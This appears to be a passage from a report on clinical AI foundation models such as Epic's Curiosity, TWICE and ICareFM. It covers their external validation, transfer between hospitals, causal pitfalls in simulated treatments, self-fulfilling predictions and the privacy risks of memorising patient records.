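The AUROC is 0.72 at A and 0.71 at B, so the model ranks patients almost as well at B. But every predicted risk at B is twice the real one. If both hospitals send a nurse to patients with a predicted risk above 20%, each will visit 200 people. None of the 200 at B has a real risk above 20%.

A model can also underestimate risk. *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* followed 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems. The model ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.815, but it was poorly calibrated and underestimated the risk of those who later had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. It flagged only 185 of these 2,362 patients. An external test that reports only AUROC, as Delphi-2M's Danish test did, therefore can't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

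### From Boston to Chicago

Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, measured how much accuracy a next-token model lost at a second hospital. They trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on MIMIC-IV stays at the Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019, then evaluated it on stays at the University of Chicago from March 2020 to March 2022. Both hospitals' records were in a common format for intensive-care data, so the same test had the same name in each.

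The model received the first 24 hours of each stay. The researchers fitted linear probes on Boston patients and applied them unchanged in Chicago. They also fine-tuned the model in Boston, and then again on a small set of Chicago patients. The table gives AUROCs. For intensive care and ventilation, it covers only patients who had not needed them in the first 24 hours.

| Outcome | Probe, Boston | Probe, Chicago | Fine-tuned in Boston, tested in Chicago | Fine-tuned in both, tested in Chicago |
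|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.783 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Admission to intensive care | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.853 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

The probe for death worked almost as well in Chicago as in Boston, while the probe for intensive care was barely better than guessing. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that death is a distinct event that every hospital records, but admission to intensive care also depends on free beds and local rules, which the record may not show. A hospital that tested only predictions of death would have wrongly concluded that the model transferred well.

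The study can't separate the effect of a new hospital from that of the pandemic, because all the Boston data came before the pandemic and all the Chicago data came during it. The records also differed. The first 24 hours took up about 97 tokens on average in the Boston test set and 405 in Chicago. African American patients made up 17% of the Boston test stays and 65% of those in Chicago. The common format also lost information, since it gave potassium measured in whole blood the same token as potassium measured in serum. Doctors sometimes need that distinction to tell a false alarm from a dangerous result.

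### Transfer between three health systems

The same group's next study, *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026), covered a longer period and more hospitals. It used 122,251 intensive-care hospitalisations from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and the Boston hospital. The group trained models at each site and tested them at all three. The 12 outcomes, all occurring after the first 24 hours, included death, ventilation, dangerously high potassium and low blood pressure.

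| Model | Average AUROC at the same site | Average AUROC at another site | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event model with probes | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 |

The event model's average PR-AUC was slightly lower than the boosted trees' at the same site (0.341 against 0.345) but clearly higher at another site (0.315 against 0.256), so its drop between sites was about a third as large. This is good evidence that pretraining produces representations that remain useful at other sites.

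However, the comparison may unfairly favour the event model. The paper describes fitting the probes "on each respective training set", which probably means on labelled patients from the hospital where the test took place. If so, the event model's probes were fitted to local labels, while the boosted trees were trained only at another hospital. The loss of 0.025 would then apply to a hospital that takes a pretrained model and fits new probes to it. A hospital that also reused the existing probes could see a much larger loss, as happened in the 2025 study.

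Data from other hospitals helped most when a hospital had little data of its own. With fewer than roughly 3,000 local training examples, a model trained at the other two sites generally did better than one trained locally, though the threshold varied by hospital and measure. When all the local data were available, training on all three sites together raised the event model's average AUROC only from 0.810 to 0.816. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* also found that local models usually do better once a hospital has enough data. It found that simpler models transfer better than complex ones, but in the three-site study logistic regression lost about as much performance as boosted trees when moved between hospitals.

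The three-site study partly tested how well predictions hold up in later years. In Chicago and at Northwestern, Burkhart and colleagues trained on the earliest 70% of stays from 2018 to 2024 and tested on the latest 20%. The event model scored 0.801 in Chicago and 0.809 at Northwestern, so it still predicted fairly well after a gap of a few years. To measure how much the gap lowered the scores, if at all, the researchers would also need a random split at the same hospitals. They couldn't test later years in Boston, because MIMIC-IV shifts each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy.

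### ICareFM and other intensive-care models

*A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* presents ICareFM, which was trained on 650,000 patient stays in the United States, several European countries and China. The model learns to predict when events will happen, and it takes measurements such as heart rate directly instead of a sequence of coded events. Its developers report that it consistently outperformed conventional models and recent foundation models, including at hospitals that supplied no training data.

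A later test at the Robert Bosch hospital in Stuttgart measured how many labelled local patients a hospital would need to train a model as good as ICareFM. After being adapted in stages, ICareFM did better than local models trained on more than 60,000 stays, according to CAIM's (2026) announcement of a talk at the Medical University of Vienna. The speaker, Moritz Fuchs, had worked on the evaluation at the Bosch Health Campus. The announcement gives no AUROCs, so the difference could be small.

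This figure is far above the 3,000 examples in the American study, but the comparisons differ because the Stuttgart model was adapted, while the American model was trained only at other hospitals. The Stuttgart result therefore supports starting from a pretrained model and adapting it, but doesn't show that a hospital can skip the adaptation.

How well a model transfers also depends on which database it was trained on. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) trained a separate model on each of three databases and tested each one on the other two. The model from MIMIC-IV lost 1.0 to 1.8 AUROC points, while the model from the older MIMIC-III lost 4.1 to 4.8. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital, so tests between those two show the effect of time more than that of a new hospital.

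Developers can also weaken an external test by using it repeatedly. *ICare-DT* (2026) reports that early versions of another intensive-care model, trained on the American eICU database, predicted death in MIMIC-III with AUROCs from 0.762 to 0.808. Its developers disclose that they used the MIMIC-III test set in 21 rounds of work, none registered in advance. Each time developers see the results, they can choose the version that happens to suit the test data, which makes the final score higher than it would be at a hospital whose data they had not used.

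### What Curiosity's random split leaves untested

Waxler and colleagues chose Curiosity's test patients at random, so the published scores measure how well the model works for new patients under familiar conditions. They do not measure how well it works at new hospitals or in later years, or whether it works equally well for men and women or for patients of different races.

The lack of testing at other hospitals may matter less for Curiosity than for a model trained in one city. According to Waxler and colleagues, only health systems that contribute data to Cosmos can use its data and applications, so many of Curiosity's users will have supplied some of its training records. But the model could work badly at one of the 310 health systems even if its average performance is good, and some systems may join after training. The lack of testing on later years matters to every user, because the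 published models were trained on records that ended in April 2025 and any hospital using them now is predicting later events.

Epic could run these tests with the data it already has. For the hospital test, it could leave 30 health systems out of training, along with every patient who had ever used one of them. Cosmos combines a patient's records from different systems, so the same person could otherwise appear in both training and testing. For the time test, Epic could train on records up to the end of 2022 and test on later ones. Both tests require retraining, but Epic could get a first result with less compute by starting with the smallest model.

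Comparing patient groups would need no retraining. The test set contains about 11.8 million people, so a group that makes up 1% of patients would have around 118,000. A single hospital would have far fewer. If 500 of its test patients belong to a group with a 2% risk, it can expect only ten cases. Chance alone could then make the observed rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 3.3%, so the hospital could not tell whether the model's predicted risks for that group were right or double the true risk.

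### Epic's earlier models

Epic's older task-specific models are a useful precedent because many hospitals have tested them independently. Epic trained these models on data from a few hospitals and offered them to its other customers. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, although its results section gives the number of sites as 40.

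| Prediction | Average AUROC in outside tests | Lowest to highest | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointment | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.77 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models fell short of Epic's reported ranges. The evidence is strongest for sepsis, because all the outside tests covered general hospital patients and even the best result was below Epic's range. The evidence is weak for readmission, because the average includes one study limited to cancer patients and another of 467 patients receiving antibiotics through a drip outside hospital, where the AUROC was 0.51. At the four American hospitals that tested the readmission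 model on general inpatients, its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.76, close to Epic's 0.73.

The end-of-life result needs a similar correction. Two of its three studies included only cancer patients, who are harder to rank because they are more alike than patients in general. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and had an AUROC of 0.82, better than the average but still well below Epic's 0.89.

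Sepsis results can also differ widely between hospitals, and one study of nine hospitals produced both the highest score and the lowest. The two hospitals with the lowest scores had the most sepsis, at about 12% of patients compared with 4% to 8% at the others, but with only nine hospitals this could be a coincidence. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) studied 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alarm threshold tested, the model found a third of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were right.

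Epic replied that the studies had mostly tested its first-generation models. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* quotes a spokesperson who said that the current sepsis model can be adapted to each site, that a 2026 paper in *JAMA Network Open* had validated it independently at four health systems, and that Epic already advises customers to validate models locally. This is a fair objection to using 0.65 as the current model's score, but the older results still show that a vendor's figures from three sites can be a poor guide to performance at other hospitals.

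Sepsis models can transfer well to other hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the Sepsis Watch model at four sites in a community health system. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, but its PR-AUC was only 0.177 to 0.252, so a hospital would still need to check how many false alarms it raised.

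### Patients with little recorded care

A model can also fail for some patients at a hospital where it works well on average. Curiosity's eligibility rule removes many people who rarely see a doctor, so what the model learned and its test results may not apply to them. People who pass the rule but still get little care can look healthier in the records than they are.

An ordinary calibration check may miss this problem. Suppose 10% of insured patients and 10% of uninsured patients have kidney disease, but doctors diagnose 80% of the insured cases and only 40% of the uninsured ones. The recorded rates are then 8% and 4%. A model that predicts these rates will be perfectly calibrated against the records in both groups, but it will understate the true risk by 2 percentage points for insured patients and 6 for uninsured patients. To find the error, the hospital would have to offer kidney tests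 to a random sample from each group, including people with no symptoms.

Race and insurance can be proxies for access to care in such predictions. Curiosity's input has tokens for race but none specifically for insurance. If Black patients in the training data had less access to specialists, the model could learn to predict fewer specialist diagnoses for a Black patient than for a white patient with the same symptoms. Removing the race tokens might not help much, because other entries, such as frequent emergency visits and few office visits, can reflect similar information.

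The Chicago study instead compared groups by how unusual a patient's record was. Burkhart and colleagues used a method called an isolation forest to find patients whose representations were far from the usual pattern in Boston. It marked 9% of stays in the Boston test set as unusual, and 48% of stays in Chicago. This was a useful warning that the data had changed, and it didn't require knowing the patients' later outcomes.

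Identifying patients with unusual records did not show which predictions to trust. For admission to intensive care, the probe's AUROC in Chicago was 0.507 for patients with unusual records and only 0.556 for the others. For death in hospital, the probe did slightly better for patients with unusual records (0.874 against 0.856). The accuracy tables do not divide patients by race or sex, so they can't show whether the drop in Chicago was larger for African American patients.

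### Recalibration and local training

Recalibration is the simplest repair. A hospital compares the model's predictions with what happened to its own past patients, then fits two numbers, a and b, to correct the predicted risk p:

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b × log(p/(1 − p))

In the invented readmission example, a = −0.96 and b = 0.92 turn hospital B's predictions of 5% and 30% into about 2.5% and 15%, which are the true rates. As long as b is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays the same. It would therefore have been little use for predicting intensive-care admission in Chicago, where the probe barely separated patients who were admitted from those who weren't. Recalibration also can't correct for missed diagnoses, because the hospital would be fitting a and b to the same incomplete records.

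Local fine-tuning can also improve the ranking. In Chicago, it raised the AUROC for intensive-care admission from 0.615 to 0.766 and for ventilation from 0.675 to 0.808, using only about 7,000 training stays. But it lowered the AUROC for death from 0.914 to 0.892 and for long stays from 0.750 to 0.727. The training patients were all first admitted in the first five weeks of the study period, at the start of the pandemic, and only about 150 of the stays ended in death. The model may have adapted to an unusual period and had too few deaths to learn from. A hospital with results like these could use the locally tuned model for intensive care and ventilation, and keep the original for death and long stays.

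A hospital with few labels can instead continue the pretraining on its own records. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* tested this with the Stanford event model at a children's hospital in Toronto and on MIMIC-IV. According to Burkhart and colleagues, the model quickly matched the best local performance. The Stanford model may have done badly at Columbia because Jeanselme and colleagues fitted new probes there but did not continue the pretraining. But further pretraining can't restore codes that the vocabulary leaves out, so the hospital should first count how many of its events reach the model.

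Whichever repair the hospital chooses, it should fit the repair to patients treated before a certain date and test it on patients treated afterwards, because a random split would hide any further change over time. The hospital will also have to repeat the test after release, because its patients and treatments will keep changing.

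## Using predictions to choose a treatment

A doctor choosing a drug needs to know what would happen to this patient with it and without it. A model trained to predict the next event estimates what usually happens to patients whose doctors prescribed the drug. The two differ whenever the doctors' reasons for prescribing also affect the outcome.

### A drug that saves lives but looks harmful

Suppose 1,000 patients have a mild form of a disease and 1,000 have a severe form. A drug halves the risk of death in both groups, from 4% to 2% and from 40% to 20%. Doctors give it to most of the severe cases but few of the mild ones:

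| | Mild | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Deaths among them | 2 (2%) | 180 (20%) | 182 (18.2%) |
| Untreated patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Deaths among them | 36 (4%) | 40 (40%) | 76 (7.6%) |

If all 2,000 patients took the drug, 11% would die, compared with 22% if none did. Yet in the last column, the drug seems to more than double the risk of death. Statisticians call this error confounding by indication, because the reason for prescribing (the indication) also affects the outcome.

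If the record shows severity, an analyst can correct the error by weighting the mild and severe groups by their share of all patients:

P(death if everyone takes the drug) = 2% × 0.5 + 20% × 0.5 = 11%

The misleading figure of 18.2% comes from weighting them by their share of treated patients, which is 10% and 90%.

Adjusting for an imperfect record of severity only partly solves the problem. Suppose doctors judge severity at the bedside, and the record contains only a blood test that is abnormal in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Weighting by test result gives a death rate of 17.0% with the drug and 10.0% without it, so the drug still looks harmful. *EHRs and RCTs* points out that some patient characteristics that affect both treatment and outcome may be missing from the record altogether.

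### Adding a drug to a simulated timeline

Comparing treatments with an event model seems easy. A user adds the drug's tokens to the end of the patient's history, simulates her future, and compares the result with simulations that block the drug.

Suppose a model learns from the 2,000 patients above, but their records have no token for severity. Before the doctor decides on treatment, the model predicts a 12.9% risk of death for a new patient, which is the average for everyone. That forecast is correct as long as doctors keep prescribing as they do now. When the user adds the drug's token to the record, the predicted risk rises to 18.2%, because 90% of the patients with that token in the training data were severe cases. When the user blocks the token, the predicted risk falls to 7.6%.

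A test on held-out records would not reveal the error. Of the real patients who took the drug, 18.2% did die, so the model is perfectly calibrated for them.

### When a simulation can estimate a treatment's effect

Adding a treatment to a patient's record and simulating what follows is a form of g-computation, an established way to estimate treatment effects. It can give the right answer if the record contains everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Similar patients must also have received each option, because if every severely ill patient took the drug, the data can't show what would have happened to them without it.

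The treatment also needs a clear definition. Curiosity's drug tokens leave out the dose, so adding metformin to a history simulates the mix of doses that doctors usually prescribe to such patients.

*Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) simulates changes that correspond less clearly to a treatment. The researchers trained an event model on more than 300,000 patients, then changed three entries in patients' histories: age, C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) and creatinine (a marker of kidney function). They conclude that such models can simulate "what if" scenarios for individual patients. But doctors can't change a patient's age, and dialysis lowers creatinine without curing the kidneys. Editing a creatinine result shows how much the model relies on that result, but little about what any treatment would do.

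Randomised trials provide a better check. Chance decides who gets the drug in a trial, so severe cases are spread about evenly between the groups. Researchers can select patient records that meet a completed trial's entry criteria, simulate the patients' outcomes with and without the drug, and compare the difference with the trial's result. This method, called trial emulation, works only if the records contain the data needed to check those criteria and identify the trial's treatments and outcomes.

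### TWICE: testing simulated treatments in intensive care

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually thorough set of checks in *TWICE*. TWICE is an event model with 79 million parameters, trained on the intensive-care records of 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. Its encoding resembles Curiosity's but also covers vital signs, ventilator settings and deaths.

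TWICE makes good forecasts. Using 50 simulated futures per patient, it achieved an average AUROC of 0.836 on 19 tasks, compared with 0.834 for the best of 144 set-ups trained on labelled examples. It was better at predicting several events within the next day, such as the start of ventilation, but worse at predicting death.

The researchers then tested simulated treatments in seven situations. For high potassium, they worked as follows:

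1. They found 221 moments when a patient's potassium reached 6.0 millimoles per litre or more and the patient had received no potassium-lowering drug for 24 hours.
2. They simulated 50 futures from each moment with all the tested drugs blocked.
3. For each drug, they simulated 50 more futures and added an order 63 minutes after the high result, the typical delay in the training data. After that, care continued as the model predicted.
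4. They compared how often the next potassium result within four hours was below 5.5.

They decided in advance which way each result should go. Besides the recommended treatments, they tested opposite treatments, known side effects, and pantoprazole, a stomach drug that shouldn't affect any of the outcomes within hours. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points:

| Order added | Outcome | Expected change | Simulated change |
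|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Potassium below 5.5 | Rise | +1.8 |
| Potassium chloride | Potassium below 5.5 | Fall | +1.3 |
| Norepinephrine | Blood pressure back to an acceptable level | Rise | −1.4 |
| Insulin | Dangerously low blood sugar | Rise | +3.1 |
| Dexmedetomidine (a sedative) | Very slow heart rate | Rise | +3.3 |
| Dexamethasone (a steroid) | High blood sugar | Rise | +10.9 |

TWICE got all four tested side effects right, and pantoprazole barely changed its forecasts. Side effects are less prone to confounding because doctors rarely prescribe a drug to cause them. These results suggest the model has learned something about what the drugs do.

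The model failed on the outcomes that doctors were trying to change. In the four situations that had an opposite treatment, that treatment never made the simulated patient worse. Giving potassium to someone with high potassium appeared to help almost as much as giving insulin, and giving a ventilated patient less oxygen appeared to help as much as giving more.

Lyu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the potassium result. Blood cells sometimes burst in the sample tube and release potassium, making the result falsely high. A doctor who recognises this may still prescribe potassium chloride, and the next result will be lower because the first one was wrong. The model then learns that a potassium order after a high result predicts a lower result. Norepinephrine has the opposite problem. Doctors start it when blood pressure is low and not recovering, so the order is a sign of a sicker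 patient.

Two features of the method may also have contributed. First, the simulation blocked the tested drugs throughout the comparison futures but allowed them again after the order in the treated futures, so a simulated patient given potassium chloride could still receive insulin later. Second, an order can change how often staff take measurements. After low blood sugar, 48% of the futures with a dextrose (sugar) order included another glucose test within the hour, compared with 35% of the futures with the drugs blocked. The analysis left out futures without a test, so part of the apparent effect on glucose may come from a difference in which futures it included.

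A different kind of model might not do better. Boosted trees trained on the same situations estimated that norepinephrine cut the chance of blood pressure recovering by 14.7 percentage points, and that insulin cut the chance of potassium falling below 5.5 by 11.0 points. Both estimates are in the wrong direction and much larger than TWICE's errors, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the records.

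#### Comparison with two trials

Lyu and colleagues also emulated two randomised trials. In the ROSE trial, early use of a muscle-relaxing drug did not change deaths among patients with severe lung injury. TWICE gave a similar result, a change of 1.3 percentage points with a margin of error that included zero. In the RECOVERY trial, dexamethasone cut the death rate of ventilated COVID-19 patients by 36%. TWICE estimated a cut of only 5%, and its margin of error did not overlap with the trial's.

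The agreement with ROSE is weak evidence, because no single drug order changed TWICE's predicted risk of death by more than 2.5 percentage points in either emulation. A model that ignored treatment would also have agreed with ROSE. The groups were also tiny, with 36 patients for ROSE and 32 for RECOVERY, and TWICE had no access to COVID-19 test results.

The ROSE emulation also shows how unfinished timelines can create a false treatment effect. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per timeline, the muscle-relaxing drug appeared to raise deaths by 14.3 percentage points. The apparent increase fell to 8.2 points with 8,192 tokens and to the 1.3 given above with 32,768. Patients who die early have short timelines, so a low limit counts their deaths but drops many survivors. A hospital that ran only the 4,096-token simulation, which needs less computing, could have concluded that the drug was dangerous.

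All these treatment tests used patients from one health system, and the researchers had chosen the model's settings on the same group of patients. Lyu and colleagues conclude that TWICE can't yet distinguish the right treatment from the opposite one. They recommend the same kinds of check for other models, whose results have been mixed. They report that when FlatASCEND inserted drugs into records from the Boston hospital, most effects were in the expected direction, but the model failed a test in which nothing should have changed.

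### Epic's plans for "what if" questions

Curiosity's developers list "what if" analysis as future work, such as asking what would happen if a patient started metformin today. They plan to add training objectives for estimating the effects of decisions. They haven't published a test like Lyu and colleagues', so doctors shouldn't use the current model to compare drugs.

Epic's Seth Hain discusses the difference between prediction and causation in the NEJM AI podcast episode *Epic's Approach to AI with Seth Hain* (2026). He also discusses why understanding causality is essential and why hospitals should be cautious about using models to guide interventions.

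But some of the uses Epic has suggested are already choices between interventions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic unveils AI model for clinical foresight*, the company said the model could help decide whether to admit a patient with abdominal pain, or whether an early discharge is safe. If doctors have always admitted similar patients and nearly all of them recovered, the simulated timelines will contain few complications. That may be because the hospital treated those patients in time, so the timelines don't show that this patient would be safe at home.

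The risk of misuse may grow as the model becomes easier to access. Epic plans to build Curiosity into its record software in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, said Curiosity could offer possible answers "even when there's no published study to review". This is an advantage for forecasts, but when choosing treatments, doctors would rely on the model most where there is no trial to check it against.

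Another Epic tool, Best Care Choices for My Patient, already shows doctors how similar patients in Cosmos responded to different treatments. Fierce Healthcare reports that nearly 60 organisations use it. Epic originally planned to pilot it for high blood pressure, according to the company's *‘Best Care’ Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022). The tool can mislead in the same way as the table of mild and severe cases if "similar" patients differ in something the record leaves out. A hospital should ask Epic how the tool accounts for doctors' reasons for choosing each treatment, and whether its comparisons match the results of blood pressure trials.

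### Forecasts that cause the outcome they predict

Even an accurate forecast can harm patients if doctors use it to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer centre that wants to spare patients near the end of life the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it would have helped.

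With invented numbers, the centre might treat only patients whose predicted chance of surviving six months is above 50%:

| Tumour | Patients | Predicted survival | Survival when everyone was treated | Survival under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 1,000 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The new rule causes 200 extra deaths within six months. Yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap between the two groups has widened, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would think the model had improved.

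Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under ordinary conditions. They consider a yes-or-no characteristic that divides patients into two groups, and a treatment that doctors used to give to everyone or to nobody. A new rule gives it only to patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after the rule is introduced. If the rule gives the treatment to the group with the better predicted outcome, and the treatment harms neither group, the model is always self-fulfilling, however accurate it was on old records.

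Whether patients gain or lose depends on what doctors did before:

| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers many hospital warning systems. In the earlier readmission example, 200 of hospital A's 1,000 patients had a 30% risk and the rest had a 5% risk. If nurses start visiting the 200 and halve their risk to 15%, 30 fewer patients return. But the AUROC falls from 0.72 to 0.62, so the hospital might switch off a model that was working.

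Calibration can also mislead. Poor calibration is a useful warning in the radiotherapy example, where only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive instead of the predicted 40%. But the readmission model also becomes badly calibrated, because using it prevented readmissions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed nobody's outcome, either because treatment stayed the same or because the change made no difference. Perfectly stable calibration is therefore a bad sign in a model meant to improve treatment.

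This setting is simpler than a real hospital, where doctors rarely treat everyone or nobody, other policies change at the same time, and harms and benefits can cancel out among patients with the same predicted risk. The table is best used as a reason to measure deaths, readmissions and treatment decisions directly, ideally in a trial that gives only some clinicians access to the model.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a real example of this danger from small cell lung cancer, where scores such as the Manchester score are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment. That is reasonable if the treatment would not help them, but doctors can't tell from the score whether it would.

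### How these outcomes enter later training data

Retraining on recent records can make the harm permanent. Once patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive radiotherapy, a retrained model would predict 20% survival for them and be well calibrated again. The case for withholding treatment would then look stronger. The new records would also contain no patients with fast-growing tumours who had received radiotherapy, so the model could not learn from those records that the treatment had helped.

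Retraining can also undo a benefit. If the readmission model learns from patients who received nurse visits, it will lower their predicted risk from 30% to 15%. If the hospital sends nurses only to patients with a predicted risk above 20%, the visits will stop and the real risk will return to 30%. The next update will raise the prediction again, and the cycle will start over.

Curiosity could face both problems. Epic says Cosmos is updated as care is delivered, so once doctors use Curiosity routinely, the results of decisions that Curiosity influenced will also enter Cosmos. The published vocabulary has no token to show that a doctor saw a prediction, so a later version could not distinguish those patients from others.

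A widely shared model makes this harder to detect. If one hospital stops treating a group of patients because of its model, records from other hospitals will still show how similar patients fare with treatment. That comparison disappears if hundreds of hospitals apply the same threshold to the same model. Epic and its customers could reduce the problem by recording each prediction shown, the threshold in use and the treatment the patient received. They would also need some clinics where the predictions did not affect care.

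### Planning beds and follow-up

Some hospital decisions, such as how many beds or nurses to plan for, need only a forecast. In the example of mild and severe cases, the model's 12.9% risk of death was correct for this kind of planning, even though the model was badly wrong about the drug. Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity* (2026) lists hospital operations among the model's intended uses, and its forecasts are easiest to defend there.

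Such forecasts still assume that care will continue as it did in the training data. Planning based on them can also affect the outcome. If a hospital closes beds because the model predicts few admissions, doctors will have to send more patients home, and the low forecast will appear correct.

Follow-up calls are a less clear case because they are meant to prevent the event being forecast. Suppose nurses can call 50 patients. The 50 with the highest risk have advanced cancer, and 20 of them will return to hospital whether or not a nurse calls. Among the next 50, ten will return if nobody calls, but calls would prevent five of those readmissions by preventing mistakes with tablets. A risk estimate is a sensible starting point for the list, but the hospital also needs evidence about who benefits from a call.

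Doctors can sometimes combine a forecast with a trial result, but they need the right starting risk. If a trial shows that a drug halves deaths, the risk with everyone taking the drug is 11%. Halving the model's 12.9% forecast would give about 6.5%, which is too low because half of the patients behind that forecast were already taking the drug. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment. Such a model would give the untreated risk of 22%, which doctors could then halve. Building one from patient records requires information about why doctors prescribed treatment, which was missing from the simulations.

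## Protecting the patients whose records were used

Hospitals rarely ask each patient for permission before adding their records to a training set. Instead, they de-identify the records by removing names, addresses and hospital numbers. But a medical history can identify a person even without a name, and a model may reproduce parts of the records it was trained on.

### Why removing names is not enough

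Suppose a hospital database covers ten years and 300,000 patients, each of whom visited on 10 different days. A man knows three dates on which his neighbour went to the hospital. If visits fall at random, the chance that any given other patient visited on all three dates is (10/3,650)³, or about 1 in 49 million. The chance that anyone else in the database did is about 0.6%. He can therefore almost certainly identify her record and read the rest of it.

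Developers can blur the dates, as those of MIMIC-IV and Curiosity did. This would defeat the neighbour's search, but it leaves the codes and their order unchanged, so someone who knows about a patient's rare operation, twin pregnancy and broken hip may still be able to find the record. Blurring also stopped Burkhart and colleagues from testing predictions for later years in Boston.

An event model adds a different risk, because people who never see the records may be able to query the model. Four terms describe what can go wrong:

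| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | The model retains details of one patient's record, beyond general medical patterns | Given the start of her history, it reproduces an unusual later operation |
| Re-identification | Someone links a record without a name to a named person | The neighbour finds her record from three dates |
| Membership inference | Someone finds out whether a person's record was in the training data | An employer learns that a job applicant's record was used |
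| Attribute inference | Someone uses known facts about a person to learn a sensitive one | A relative learns that she has hepatitis C |

The harm from membership inference depends on the dataset. Learning that someone is among Curiosity's 106 million training patients reveals little, but if a model were trained only on records from an HIV clinic, learning that someone was in the training data would reveal a diagnosis.

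### Telling memorisation from a good prediction

A model that correctly predicts a sensitive diagnosis may have memorised the patient's record, or it may have inferred the diagnosis from general medical patterns. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with tuberculosis. A model should flag tuberculosis as a possibility for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but it should not do so for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain just because that patient's training record contained the disease.

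They designed six tests for a model that outsiders can query but not open, and tried them on EHRMamba2, an event model trained on MIMIC-IV:

| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Compared generated events with the real next 100 codes of 3,000 training patients | Closer matches when the model received more history |
| Sensitive diagnosis | Removed codes for a sensitive condition from the history, then checked whether the model generated it | Weak from age alone, better with longer histories |
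| Probing | Trained a classifier to find sensitive diagnoses in the model's internal representations | AUROC around 0.5 |
| Membership | Compared the model's confidence on training and test patients | No significant difference |
| Perturbation | Changed the patient's age and repeated the prediction | In two published examples, similar predictions at similar ages |
| Subgroups | Gave the model diagnoses or procedures that occur only once in the training data | Two codes raised concern |

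The trajectory test shows why similarity is a poor measure of harm. The closest matches were short stretches of routine blood tests, mostly with normal results, which a model can predict correctly for almost anyone.

The second test covered infectious diseases, substance abuse and mental health conditions. A patient counted as flagged if more than 30% of their generated timelines contained the condition. Given only a patient's age, the model flagged nobody. Given the first 50 codes of the record, it flagged 202 patients for mental health conditions and was correct for 72% of them. For substance abuse, it flagged 162 and was correct for 58%.

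Some of these predictions have an obvious medical explanation. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and doctors might well suspect HIV too. Tonekaboni and colleagues were more worried about a 48-year-old with a history of falls and a short emergency visit. Alcohol abuse appeared in 31% of the timelines the model generated for that patient, although the history contained no obvious clue. However, doctors associate repeated falls in middle age with alcohol, so the prediction could still reflect a general pattern.

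The perturbation test is meant to settle such cases. If the model predicts hepatitis C for a woman of 52 but not for an otherwise identical woman of 51 or 53, it has probably memorised something about one patient. A gradual change with age is weaker evidence of memorisation, because many diseases become more or less common as people get older. The test could miss memorisation if the rest of the history is distinctive enough to trigger the memorised prediction at any age.

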